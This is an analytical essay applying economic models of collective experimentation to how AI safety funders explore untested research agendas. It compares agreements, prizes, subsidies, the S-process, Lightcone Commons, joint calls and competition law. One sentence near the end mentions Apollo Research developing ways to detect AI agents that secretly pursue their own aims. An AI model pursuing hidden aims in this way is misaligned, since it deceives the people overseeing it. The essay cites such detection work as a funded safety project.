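In the exponential model, a bad agenda wastes money but does no other damage. Some AI research could do more, for example by making it easier to build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. Suppose that each funder-year spent on a bad agenda also does harm worth *H* to other people. Funders who counted everyone's gains and losses would stop at

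*p* = *μ*(*s* + *H*) / [*N*(*g* − *s*) + *μ*(*g* + *H*)]

In the five-funder example, the belief at which funders should stop exploring rises from 0.029 when there is no harm to 0.10 when *H* is about 2.7 times the yearly yield of one budget spent on the established agenda. Selfish funders who ignore the harm also stop at 0.10, so at this level of harm they explore exactly as much as they should, though too slowly. If the harm is greater, they explore too much despite free-riding, and getting them to explore more would make things worse. When *H* reaches ten times the yearly yield, nobody who starts with a belief of 0.25 should test the agenda. Wu and O'Connor similarly point out that what scientists would learn from nuclear tests is not always worth the damage from contaminating land.

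Waiting can also prevent wasteful duplication, but only if another funder has already started the work. In the exponential model, a second funder's work always has its own chance of a breakthrough, but in practice two groups running the same experiment may learn little more than one. If a foundation has begun a $1 million pilot study and will publish the results in six months, a second foundation should usually wait for them before paying for an identical study. The second foundation has more reason to go ahead if the first study's results are likely to be ambiguous or if its own study would test the agenda in a different way.

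## Which agreements and rewards restore exploration in theory?

Without intervention, the five selfish funders stop exploring at a belief of 0.10 instead of 0.029, and they explore too slowly before then. The remedies economists have studied change what happens to a funder that holds back, but leave the funders selfish. Some make exploration faster, some make it last longer, and a few do both.

### Agreeing to stop if anyone stops

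The funders could agree to all explore, and to all stop if one of them stops. Markov perfect equilibrium rules out such responses to past behavior. Hörner and colleagues removed that restriction in a model where players can change course only at fixed, very short intervals.

Suppose the belief in the five-funder example is 0.15, and the funders have agreed to spend their whole budgets on the untested agenda until the belief falls to 0.10. Each can then expect a payoff of 1.14 a year. If one funder skips a month, it saves 0.03 of what its budget would yield in a year on the established agenda, but the other four notice and stop exploring. The defector's expected payoff drops to about 1.05 a year, the same as for a funder with no neighbours. No punishment could be harsher, since any funder can always explore alone. In present value, the defector loses about 0.9 of a year's yield to save 0.03,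 so it does better to keep to the agreement.

The punishment also hurts the four funders who did nothing wrong, so they need a reason to carry it out. In the equilibria that Hörner and colleagues construct, players who are punishing a defection explore only when they are very optimistic. If one of them breaks ranks and explores, the punishment continues. Otherwise, a public lottery in each round decides whether cooperation resumes, and the prospect of resuming makes the wait worthwhile. (When a single breakthrough settles everything, the strategies are more complicated, but they lead to nearly the same payoffs if the intervals are short.)

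The threat weakens near the cut-off because there is less exploration left to withhold. At a belief of 0.11, a defector would lose 0.24 of a year's yield. At 0.101 it would lose 0.03, less than the 0.05 it would save by skipping a month. At that point a funder continues only because its own trial is still just worth the cost, which it no longer is below 0.10.

The five funders could not extend the agreement to a belief of, say, 0.09. If the last round of trials failed, everyone would stop anyway, so a funder that had skipped the round would lose nothing. If a trial succeeded, all five would adopt the agenda permanently, and nobody would give up a proven agenda just to punish a defector. Since neither outcome allows a punishment, each funder would skip the last round. The round before it would then become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out each earlier round until the belief was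 back at 0.10.

The agreement therefore leaves the amount of exploration at 5.5 funder-years, but the funders complete it in 1.1 years. At the start, each funder can expect 1.45 a year, compared with 1.34 when they behave alike without punishments and 1.54 under the joint plan. They obtain almost two thirds of the possible gain from pooling their results, compared with a fifth without punishments.

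### Why gradual news makes the threat stronger

Hörner and colleagues prove that the same kind of agreement can achieve the full cooperative benchmark when at least some of the news is gradual, as in Bolton and Harris's model. A small piece of good news leaves the belief between the joint cut-off and the lone funder's cut-off. In that range, a funder prefers to stop if the others have stopped, so a single defection ends all exploration. Each funder in effect decides whether the whole group continues, and weighs the cost of one trial against the information from five trials.

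Good news must also be likely enough that the prospect of losing its benefits deters a funder from skipping exploration. If the interval between decisions is a sixteenth as long, a funder saves a sixteenth as much by not exploring for one interval. But gradual news is about as likely to raise the belief as to lower it, however short the interval. In Hörner and colleagues' proof, the value that the defector puts at risk falls only to about an eighth of its earlier level, so it exceeds the saving when intervals are short enough.

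Successes that are encouraging but not conclusive fall between these cases. Funders can achieve the full benchmark only if one success at the joint cut-off would leave their belief that the option is good at or below the lone funder's cut-off. Above that cut-off, a defector would continue alone. With five funders, this condition fails whenever a good option produces at least five times as many successes as a bad one.

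In one of Hörner and colleagues' examples, the ratio is exactly five. A lone player would stop exploring at a belief of 0.455, and five players acting jointly would stop at 0.270. Under the best agreement they stop at 0.399, compared with 0.450 when they behave alike without punishments. Adding a very weak flow of gradual news hardly changes the lone and joint cut-offs, but an agreement can then get as close to 0.270 as the players like.

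These results hold only when the interval between decisions is short enough. Foundations that set budgets once a year may learn so much between decisions that even gradual news arrives in large jumps. The students in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment could react within seconds but still did not settle on the best agreement available to them.

### Keeping results private for a while

When results are public, the funders' confidence falls together, and they all want to stop at the same time. Heidhues, Rady and Strack study a model in which players can talk and see each other's choices, but see only their own results.

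Suppose two funders each decide simultaneously, once a year, whether to make a grant. As in the earlier two-funder example, a grant has a 20% chance of a breakthrough if the agenda is good, and results lose a tenth of their value each year. Both start out 62% confident that the agenda is good. If results are public, they would give up after 12 or 13 failed grants in total, although stopping after 14 would be best for them jointly.

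The two funders can reach 14 grants by agreeing to make seven each and not to discuss results until the end. Before its seventh grant, a funder has seen only its own six failures and is still 30% confident. A grant is worth making for this year's return alone if the funder is more than 25% confident, so it needs no further incentive. If it had also seen the other funder's six failures, it would have been 10% confident and would have stopped.

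Honesty is easy to sustain once the funders talk. A funder with a success loses nothing by announcing it. Falsely claiming one would not help a funder, because the other would then support the agenda whatever happened, and the liar could learn nothing from the other funder's later choices. The delay in sharing good news also does no harm, because a funder that heard of a success sooner would only have continued the grants it was already making.

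The arrangement is harder to justify when the funders start out less optimistic. At an initial belief of 25%, one failure makes a funder want to pause and let the other continue. Heidhues, Rady and Strack prevent this by assuming that the other funder would take a pause as proof of an earlier success. The other funder would then support the agenda permanently and report nothing more, so the one that paused would learn nothing by waiting. With this assumption, the two can make the jointly optimal eight grants instead of the five or six they would make with public results. But a funder that had succeeded would have no reason to pause, and Renault and colleagues exclude equilibria that depend on such beliefs.

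Heidhues, Rady and Strack extend the arrangement to larger groups, as long as success in any one round is not too likely. The arrangement still requires funders to make their grants public while keeping their failures from each other for years, which they could not do if their grantees published as they went.

### Designing what an evaluator reveals

A central body that sees all the results can choose how much of them to share. *Optimal Feedback Dynamics Against Free-Riding in Collective Experimentation* (Chen, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) studies a health authority that wants people to try a new vaccine when each person would rather wait to see how others fare.

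Suppose there is a 40% chance that a vaccine is harmful. Half the population is eager and values protection at 0.5, while the other half is cautious and values it at 0.3. Anyone who takes a harmful vaccine loses 1. If the eager half goes first and the vaccine is harmful, the authority has a 50% chance of detecting the harm. If it detects none, the chance that the vaccine is harmful falls to 25%.

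If the authority publishes everything, an eager person gains 0.1 on average by going first and 0.2 by waiting for the others' results, so everyone waits and there are no results. If it publishes nothing, the eager have no reason to wait, but the cautious never take the vaccine.

Chen and colleagues propose that when the authority has found no harm, it should recommend the vaccine only some of the time, in this example half the time. If there is no recommendation, the chance of harm is then 50%, and an eager person expects no gain from the vaccine at that risk. Waiting is now worth 0.1, the same as going first, so eager people are willing to go first. Cautious people still benefit when the vaccine is recommended, because the chance of harm is then 25%, which is low enough for them.

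In the full, multi-period model, the best policy has the same form. The authority either recommends the product or doesn't, and once it stops, it never starts again. The drawback is that it sometimes abandons a product that looks safe. The authority must also commit to the policy in advance and be the only one who sees the results. An evaluator advising hundreds of small donors might meet these conditions, but five foundations that read the same papers do not.

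### Prizes

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) considers an organiser who wants one success and offers a prize for it. The contestants care only about the prize, and nobody can see how hard they try.

In a public winner-takes-all contest, the organiser announces the first success at once and gives the winner the whole prize. A rival's success ends the contest, so contestants gain nothing by waiting to see whether others succeed. Each stops when the expected winnings no longer cover the cost of trying, which happens at a belief of *c*/(*λw*), where *c* is the yearly cost and *w* is the prize. Suppose five contestants start at a belief of 0.25, with *λ* = 0.2 as before, and a year of effort costs each of them 1, the yield of the established agenda. With a prize of 30, they stop at a belief of 0.167, and if the agenda is good, they have a 40% chance of discovering it.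 More contestants would reach the stopping belief sooner, but the chance of discovery would stay the same.

Such a contest reaches the joint optimum only if the prize equals the full social value of the innovation. In the five-funder example, a breakthrough gives each funder an extra 3 a year permanently, which is worth 30 today, or 150 across all five. The first success itself is worth another 20, so the prize would have to be 170.

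An organiser who cannot afford that much may do better by hiding successes until a deadline and then dividing the prize equally among everyone who succeeded. Neither change works alone, because contestants who know that the first winner takes everything will worry that a hidden success has already claimed the prize. If the organiser shares the prize but announces every success, a contestant who hears of none still becomes discouraged. With both changes, a contestant who has failed can reason that others may have succeeded, in which case the agenda is good and a share of the prize is still available.

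Halac and colleagues prove that the hidden, shared contest is best if a contestant who knew that all the others had succeeded would still try for an equal share. They consider only contests that never reward a later success more than an earlier one. With five contestants and a prize of 30, an equal share is 6. A year's effort on a good agenda then has an expected return of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which exceeds its cost of 1, so the condition holds. The hidden contest raises the chance of discovering a good agenda from 40% to 54%. The public winner-takes-all contest is best if even half the prize would not be worth trying for, which here means a prize below 10.

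The hidden contest wastes some effort because contestants keep working after someone has succeeded. Halac and colleagues find that it can still be worthwhile when the innovation is worth much more than the prize the organiser can offer.

### Sharing the gains from a breakthrough

Funders could also reward each other without an organiser. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, asks how collaborators should divide the gains from a breakthrough between whoever makes it and the others. The efficient rule leaves the others exactly as well off as they would have been with the established option.

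In the five-funder example, a breakthrough brings each funder 4 a year, and the first success adds the equivalent of 2 a year for the discoverer, making 22 in all. Under Wu's rule, each of the other four keeps 1 a year and passes 3 to the discoverer, who ends up with 18. A funder then gains nothing by waiting for another's breakthrough. The discoverer receives the group's whole gain, which is 17 a year, or 170 in today's value, so each funder has the same incentive to explore as the group. All five spend their whole budgets on exploration until the belief reaches 0.029, as in the joint plan.

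If the funders divided the 22 equally, each would again have a reason to let the others explore. If the discoverer took everything, the others would be worse off than with the established agenda, and all five would explore for too long because each would fear that another would win. In Halac and colleagues' contests, by contrast, the losers can go back to their usual work, so a winner-takes-all prize of the right size is efficient.

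Wu shows that the rule works even if the collaborators cannot see one another's effort. If they cannot tell who made the breakthrough, they can share the credit according to how much effort each was making when it happened. The rule also works for funders with budgets of different sizes, but it fails if some are better than others at turning effort into results. Foundations would also find it hard to carry out, because each would owe the discoverer three quarters of its gain from a successful agenda every year, and that gain here is better research, not income.

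### Paying for each trial

A subsidy can reward the trial itself, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose an outside body pays a funder an amount *σ* for each funder-year it spends on the untested agenda before a breakthrough. At the belief where the funder gives up, the subsidy must cover the difference between what the trial costs and what the information is worth to that funder:

*σ* = *s* − *gp* − *p*(*g* − *s*)/*μ*

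With the numbers used throughout, this is 1 − 10*p*. At the cooperative cut-off, the information is worth exactly one *N*th of the trial's cost to each funder, as Keller and colleagues show, so the subsidy has to cover the rest:

*σ* = (1 − 1/*N*)(*s* − *gp*ₙ) = 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.71

To keep one funder exploring down to 0.029, the subsidy must therefore be 71% of what the funder's budget would yield on the established agenda. If that budget is $10 million a year and would yield $10 million in value, the subsidy is $7.1 million a year for each funder.

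| Belief | Yield the funder gives up | Value of the information to that funder | Subsidy needed | Value of the information to the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The last column assumes that no further trials follow. The other four could pay the subsidy themselves and still gain at any belief above 0.029, but each would prefer the other three to pay.

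A subsidy that starts at a belief of 0.10 and rises as the table shows would cost about $27 million in total if no breakthrough came. A flat rate of $7.1 million from the beginning would cost about $85 million, mostly because it also pays for trials that the funders would have run anyway. But the rising subsidy requires the payer and the funder to agree on the belief at every step. A subsidy equal to the whole yield of the established agenda would be too generous, because the funder would never stop exploring.

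Paying one funder increases the amount of exploration but not its intensity, so the search at beliefs below 0.10 would be as slow as when funders take turns. If the subsidy covered the full yield that every funder gives up at each belief, none would have a reason to wait, and all five would follow the joint plan at a total cost of about $68 million.

Hörner and colleagues discuss a model of research subsidies by Besanko, Tong and Wu (2018), in which a well-designed programme can overcome free-riding if public money has no cost beyond the amount spent. If raising the money does further harm, for example because taxes discourage work, firms explore at less than full intensity even under the best subsidy.

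### What funders would have to observe

Punishments and subsidies require someone to observe how much each funder actually explores. A foundation could call an established project exploratory to collect a subsidy or appear to keep an agreement. Prizes and Wu's sharing rule avoid this problem because they reward only success.

These rewards depend on everyone agreeing about what counts as a success, which is easy in a model where one breakthrough settles the question. Suppose the judges of the public contest with a prize of 30 recognise only half of all real successes. The prize is then worth 15 to the contestants, who would stop at a belief of 0.33. They start at 0.25, so none would enter. Interpretability researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same results, so they would have good reason to doubt that judges would recognise a success.

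Agreements enforced by punishment also need a group small enough for its members to watch one another. In theory, adding funders can strengthen these agreements because a defector has more to lose, but this assumes that everyone sees every choice immediately. Five funders that each monitor the other four have 20 relationships to track in total, and 20 funders have 380. If a funder missed a grant round because it was short of staff, the others could mistake this for a defection, and all of them would then stop exploring, as the agreement requires.

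## Which funding arrangements could make AI safety funders explore more?

The theoretical remedies require funders to agree on how promising an agenda is, watch one another closely, or pay out very large sums. AI safety funders mostly use simpler arrangements. Many of these let several funders share a project's cost, which helps when each is waiting for another to pay. Fewer help when funders are waiting to learn from others' trials. Some address neither problem but can still widen exploration by making up for a shortage of staff or for blind spots that most grantmakers share.

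### How the S-process works

The S-process (simulation process) is a grantmaking procedure that Oliver Habryka, Andrew Critch and others developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Evaluators state how they would distribute money among applicants, funders state how much they trust each evaluator, and software simulates the resulting grants. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators advised a single funder, Jaan Tallinn, in the 2025 round.

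In 2026 Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the procedure to other donors through Lightcone Commons. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join.

Each evaluator writes a funding order, which shows how they would hand out money if they were the only funder in the round. An evaluator might give the first $50,000 to one project, then divide the next $200,000 between that project and a second one. The order should run well past the amount the evaluator expects to control, because others may help pay for the projects at the top, leaving money for those further down. A funder can also write an order of projects or rank evaluators instead. For example, a funder might entrust the first $600,000 to one evaluator and split anything beyond that between two.

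In a conversation that Manifund founder Austin Chen published in 2026, Habryka explained that a donor can simulate what another $1 million would pay for and read the evaluators' reasoning before deciding whether to give the $1 million, a smaller sum or nothing. By contrast, a donor who sets up a foundation has to hire people and trust them with money long before seeing any grants.

At the end of a round, each funder locks in an amount and a funding order. If one funder changes either, all the others can respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved its own final list. The funders then have two months to pay. If a funder doesn't pay in time, Lightcone Commons permanently excludes it and looks for a replacement.

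### Splitting the bill

When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. In Habryka's example, one funder would give a project at most $100,000 and another at most $150,000. They split the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000.

Suppose funder A is giving away $1 million in the round and funder B is giving away $3 million. A pays a quarter of the first $100,000, or $25,000. B pays the other $75,000 and the last $50,000, for a total of $125,000.

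| | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No platform, A gives first and B tops up | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| No platform, B gives first and A stays out | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Both enter honest funding orders | $25,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 |
| A ranks the project too low to fund it | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Both rank it too low | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Both are honest, but B brings only $1 million to the round | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

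Without the platform, A could pay anywhere from nothing to $100,000, depending on who acts first, so both funders have a reason to wait. If funding orders are honest, A pays $25,000 regardless of who looks at the project first. The S-process therefore directly addresses free-riding on money.

A can still save $25,000 by pretending not to want the project. Habryka warned Chen that evaluators may avoid ranking an organisation highly because they expect others to recommend it first. If they all do this, a project they all value gets no money. The main safeguard is that funders decide last. Habryka wants them to check whether an evaluator is gaming the system before entrusting that evaluator with money.

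This check should work best for well-known projects, because an evaluator who ranks a popular organisation last without a good explanation will look suspicious. With an untested agenda, the evaluator can always find a respectable reason to rank it low. A funder that writes its own ranking also has nobody above it to check whether the ranking is honest.

The last row of the table shows another weakness. B can lower its share of the bill by making some of its grants outside the platform. Lightcone Commons concedes that its rule for splitting costs is imperfect but considers it good enough.

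### Would bill-splitting help an untested agenda?

In the earlier example, either foundation alone would have paid for the $1 million training course, but neither would have paid for the $1 million pilot study, which was worth only $600,000 to each. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons rank projects as if they were the only funder, so the course would appear in both foundations' orders and the pilot in neither.

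The lock-in could help fund an experiment that needs both foundations, such as the pilot, if someone noticed the opportunity. Suppose the two foundations agree to put the pilot in their orders, and the simulation shows each of them paying $500,000. If one then removes it, the other sees the change and can remove it too. The first would save $500,000 but lose information worth $600,000, so it does better to leave the pilot in. The same threat does not protect a project that either foundation would fund alone, such as the course, because a foundation that dropped it would expect the other to pay for it anyway.

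In practice, evaluators would have to spot such cases among hundreds of applications and depart from the instruction to rank projects as if they were the sole funder. The S-process also does little to discourage waiting, because the lock-in binds funders only for the current round. A foundation that wants to see the pilot's results first can leave it out and come back a year later, owing nothing to those who paid for it.

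Lightcone Commons may do more to limit the effect of shared opinions. No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant, so an unusual agenda needs only one evaluator who ranks it highly and one funder who trusts that evaluator. According to Habryka, Tallinn's giving has ranged from AI safety to longevity research and campaigns for the legal rights of rivers. The lack of a veto can also make it easier for harmful projects to get funded.

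Evaluators' pay does not favour exploration, because they receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them whether it goes to established organisations or untested ones. They could attract more money by recommending projects that funders already like.

### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, or about 1% of what all AI safety funders were expected to give in 2026. Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October.

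Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders provided another $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and two funds that specialise in AI risk about $2 million each. With two smaller gifts, these came to about $14 million. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the others might have fallen just short of $10 million, so the round could have lost Tallinn's $10 million as well as Moskovitz's $5 million. Such a condition gives donors a reason not to wait for someone else to pay, provided they believe the funder who set it would withhold the money.

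Moskovitz intended to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. He funded a small trial before committing more, though the trial tested a way of making grants rather than a research agenda.

Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants. The evaluators' funding orders would be better evidence of whether the platform increased exploration than a full list of these grants. The list could not show this, because some funders would have supported the same projects anyway. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page, evaluators may publish their orders, including how much of each recommendation funders filled. A researcher could look for untested projects that received money only after several funders had agreed to share the cost, and for projects that evaluators praised in discussion but ranked low.

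### Paying back whoever went first

Grant rounds are slow, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gives some people budgets to make immediate grants, which it calls speculation grants. Lightcone Commons calls its version direct grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports the project, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the grantor's budget instead of going to the project. Habryka encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices turned out well, and to partly repay grantors for projects that nearly qualified.

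Repayment spreads the cost of funding a project early across the funders who support it later. Suppose A provides the grantor's budget, and A and B both support the project in the next round. They share the $10,000 repayment in proportion to their giving, so B contributes $7,500 and A $2,500. A ends up paying the same as if it had waited, and the project gets its money sooner.

For an untested project, A still has a reason to wait. Suppose the next round has a one in four chance of supporting the project. If A goes first, it pays $2,500 when the round supports the project and $10,000 when it doesn't, or $8,125 on average. If A waits, it pays $2,500 when the round supports the project and nothing otherwise, or $625 on average. Repayment removes the penalty for going first only when others later support the project, so most of the penalty remains for projects they are likely to reject.

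Grantors may respond by choosing projects they expect the evaluators to approve. If later rounds repay 70% of what a grantor spends, and the grantor spends the repayment on new grants each time, each original dollar eventually supports $3.33 of grants. A grantor with more unusual tastes, who gets back 20%, supports only $1.25. Research rarely produces results within three months, so evaluators will often judge a project on much the same evidence that the grantor had.

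In one recent round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants made up about $5.7 million of the $21.1 million distributed. The evaluators would have given about $4.0 million of that themselves, so most of the speculation grantors' money went to projects both groups supported, and the rest funded work the evaluators would not have. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was recommended for $1.62 million in that round. It had already received $1.12 million in speculation grants, so it received the remaining $501,000.

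Early grants also depend on the organisers' rules. In 2026 the fund stopped all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, which Habryka told Chen was the main reason for starting a separate platform. About 25 organisations had been expecting such grants, and Habryka guessed that the change delayed between $3 million and $10 million. The fund had also normally required a speculation grant for full consideration in the main round, although evaluators could make exceptions. An unusual project that no grantor liked could therefore struggle to reach people who might have liked it. Lightcone Commons dropped this requirement.

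### Joint calls

In a joint call, several funders issue one invitation for proposals and fund the chosen projects together, usually with a single panel making the selection. Each partner commits an amount at the start, which keeps partners from waiting for others to pay. This also reduces waiting to learn, because no partner can hold back its share until the others' projects have produced results.

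The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the broadest example. UK AISI lists projects in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among its first 60. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building one of them, Scientist AI, a system meant to judge how reliable information is and to reason in ways people can easily inspect. A single funder would be unlikely to have expert staff in all these fields.

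Smaller groups of funders also run joint calls. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run by Astralis Foundation with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and others set up a joint fund for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact.

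A partner can game a joint call by contributing money it would have spent on similar research anyway. If a foundation contributes $1 million and cuts its own exploratory grants by $1 million, its contribution adds no new money for exploration. Partners also have to agree on a topic, and they may choose one that none of them finds strange. The Alignment Project partly avoids this by covering many disciplines.

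Lightcone Commons combines a specialised call with a general one. Applications to the Epistemics Fund, which the research organisation Ought sponsors, also enter the platform's standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. A project that does not suit Ought can still find another funder without applying again.

### Regranting

A funder that regrants gives other people money to distribute at their own discretion. Manifund, which publishes all its grants, made 234 grants in 2025, totaling about $6 million and averaging roughly $26,000 each. Its regrantors decide independently and can approve a grant within days.

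Regranting mostly makes up for a shortage of grantmakers, and it lets people who may disagree with the foundation's staff decide where some of the money goes. It doesn't address either kind of waiting.

Regrantors may favour friends or projects that raise their own standing. Publishing the grants makes this easier to detect, but also lets other funders watch the trials without paying for any. Small grants may also cover only the start of testing a research agenda. If a regrantor pays for three months of work and no larger funder continues the support, the project may end before anyone learns much.

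### Reserved budgets for exploration

A foundation can also set aside a fixed share of its budget for research agendas that would not meet its usual standard. This addresses the problem of funders waiting to learn from each other's grants, because the foundation spends the money whether or not another funder seems likely to go first.

In the exponential model, even a small reserve would greatly increase funding at some beliefs. When the five selfish funders believe an agenda has a 15% chance of being good, they contribute a total of 17% of one budget. If each reserved a tenth of its budget for the agenda, the total would be 50% of one budget. They would also keep funding the agenda below a 10% chance, where they would otherwise stop. But at half a budget a year, they would need about 24 years to complete the 12.0 funder-years in the joint plan.

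All AI safety funders would need to commit to reserving money for exploratory projects, because otherwise the rest could free-ride on those that did. Staff can also undermine a reserve by labelling fairly safe projects as exploratory.

The case for such a reserve rests partly on complaints about how grantmakers choose projects. An online essay, *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, criticises Coefficient Giving for relying too heavily on easily recognised signs of merit, and so missing strange projects that could matter a great deal. It still concludes that the foundation probably does more good than harm.

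The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme is similar to a reserved budget, though it is a competition that covers more than AI safety. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Oh Laude-y!* that a committee will select eight teams and give each $250,000 to develop its project for six months before they compete for a multi-year $10 million grant. The programme uses $17.25 million from the US National Science Foundation alongside money from the technology industry. Bak-Coleman objects that it runs science like a startup accelerator, with a "Demo Day", and favours topics that industry prefers.

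The short first stage is also a problem for exploration. In the five-funder example, a good agenda with one funder's full budget has only about a 10% chance of a breakthrough within six months. Most teams with good agendas would reach the final without one, and the judges would have to rely on early signs or how well each team presented its work. A reserve intended to test agendas would have to last long enough for the results to help distinguish good agendas from bad ones.

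### Publishing what failed

Publishing failures saves funders from repeating them. If two funders each support a year of unsuccessful work on the same agenda and publish nothing, both remain too optimistic. With the earlier numbers, each would lower its belief from 25% to 21%, but if they shared their results, both would lower it to 18%.

But publishing results doesn't necessarily lead to more exploration. Like the oil companies in Hodgson's simulations, funders could become more likely to wait if they knew somebody else would soon publish a clear result. Publication works better alongside an arrangement that gives funders a reason to run the trials.

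AI safety funders publish much more about which grants they make than about which ones fail. Lightcone Commons lets each funder choose whether to publish its grants, but a list of grants, like Manifund's *Trace* database, does not show which projects achieved nothing. Some organisations do publish failures, as Google DeepMind did with its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, but this is less risky for a company with a large research programme than for a new organisation that needs its next grant.

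*Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) argues that jobs and funding reward AI safety researchers for choosing less ambitious problems. Braun wanted to celebrate people who had taken risks on directions that did not work out. He considered listing their projects, but was uncomfortable choosing which to include without careful analysis.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that it would have been more useful to praise only directions that had looked worthwhile in advance. Shlegeris counted the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work among these, but thought that research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. It is hard to tell a good bet that failed from a poor one unless people record their reasons at the start.

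A funder could reduce this problem by publishing, with each exploratory grant, its estimate of the chance of success and the result that would lead it to stop. It could also hold back the last part of the grant until the researchers had published a report, whatever they found. Researchers could still write a vague report to collect the money, and a funder could still announce only the failures that made it look bold. But if a funder had given ten projects a 20% chance each and eight failed, it could show critics that it had expected about that many failures.

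### Paying after success

Retroactive funding rewards work that has already proved valuable. It could help with both kinds of waiting, because the reward goes to whoever ran the trial, not to those who watched. However, somebody must pay for the work until the reward arrives. In a small round for forecasting projects on Manifund, wealthy investors could buy shares in a project that entitled them to part of any later reward.

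The essay *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment* describes a pilot scheme for funding open-source software, which anyone can use for free. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin committed over $170,000 to reward about 4,300 existing projects. Human jurors judged how much credit some projects deserved for the success of others that depended on them. Competing models then estimated the credit for every link between projects, and the organisers combined the models that came closest to the jurors' ratings. The models' builders shared a further $30,000.

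The rewards averaged about $40 per project, far too little to persuade anyone to start a risky research programme. The method might still help divide a larger sum, since many people usually contribute to a successful agenda. But the winning models are those that best predict the jurors' judgments, so any prejudice in those judgments affects thousands of projects the jurors never examined.

Retroactive rewards for unlikely successes would have to be very large. In the exponential model, an explorer who cares only about the reward and gives an agenda a 15% chance of being good needs a reward of about $33 million for each $1 million a year the work costs. The explorer must also trust the funder to pay, even though the funder could read the published result without paying. Investors in harmful projects lose only what they put in, so retroactive funding can encourage reckless bets unless the funder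 refuses to reward such bets.

### What competition law allows companies to do

AI companies can use some of the same arrangements, but they compete for customers, and American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law treats an agreement to fund research together very differently from an agreement to delay products or raise prices. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. Partners who notify the government of a venture also avoid the triple damages that competition law otherwise allows.

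Companies can therefore pay into a common fund with little risk if it supports outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports the AI Safety Fund in this way. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, which together received more than $5 million. They include Apollo Research, which is developing ways to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and the California Institute of Technology, which is working on detecting dangerous proteins.

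The fund addresses the problem of companies waiting for others to pay for research. It does less to stop them from waiting to learn from each other's results, because a company can contribute to the fund and still keep its most informative experiments private. The sums are also small for companies of this size, which could cite their contributions as evidence that they care about safety while cutting their own research on it.

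Stronger agreements carry more legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

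The lawsuit is about slowing development rather than testing research agendas, but the two can be hard to separate. Suppose the companies agreed that each would spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, and that all would stop if one cheated. They would have to show each other how they used their computing power, and each would have less left for new products. Their customers could call this an agreement to compete less.

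In November, most of the competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption could let companies present an agreement to delay products as a safety measure. Guidance could list what companies may safely share, such as failed experiments and methods for testing models, and leave out prices and release dates.

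A company can also act without an agreement with its rivals. Thinking Machines Lab can give outside researchers free use of its product, and any company can publish a failed safety experiment. Neither step gives the company access to what its rivals learn, so it has to find the work worthwhile without that benefit.
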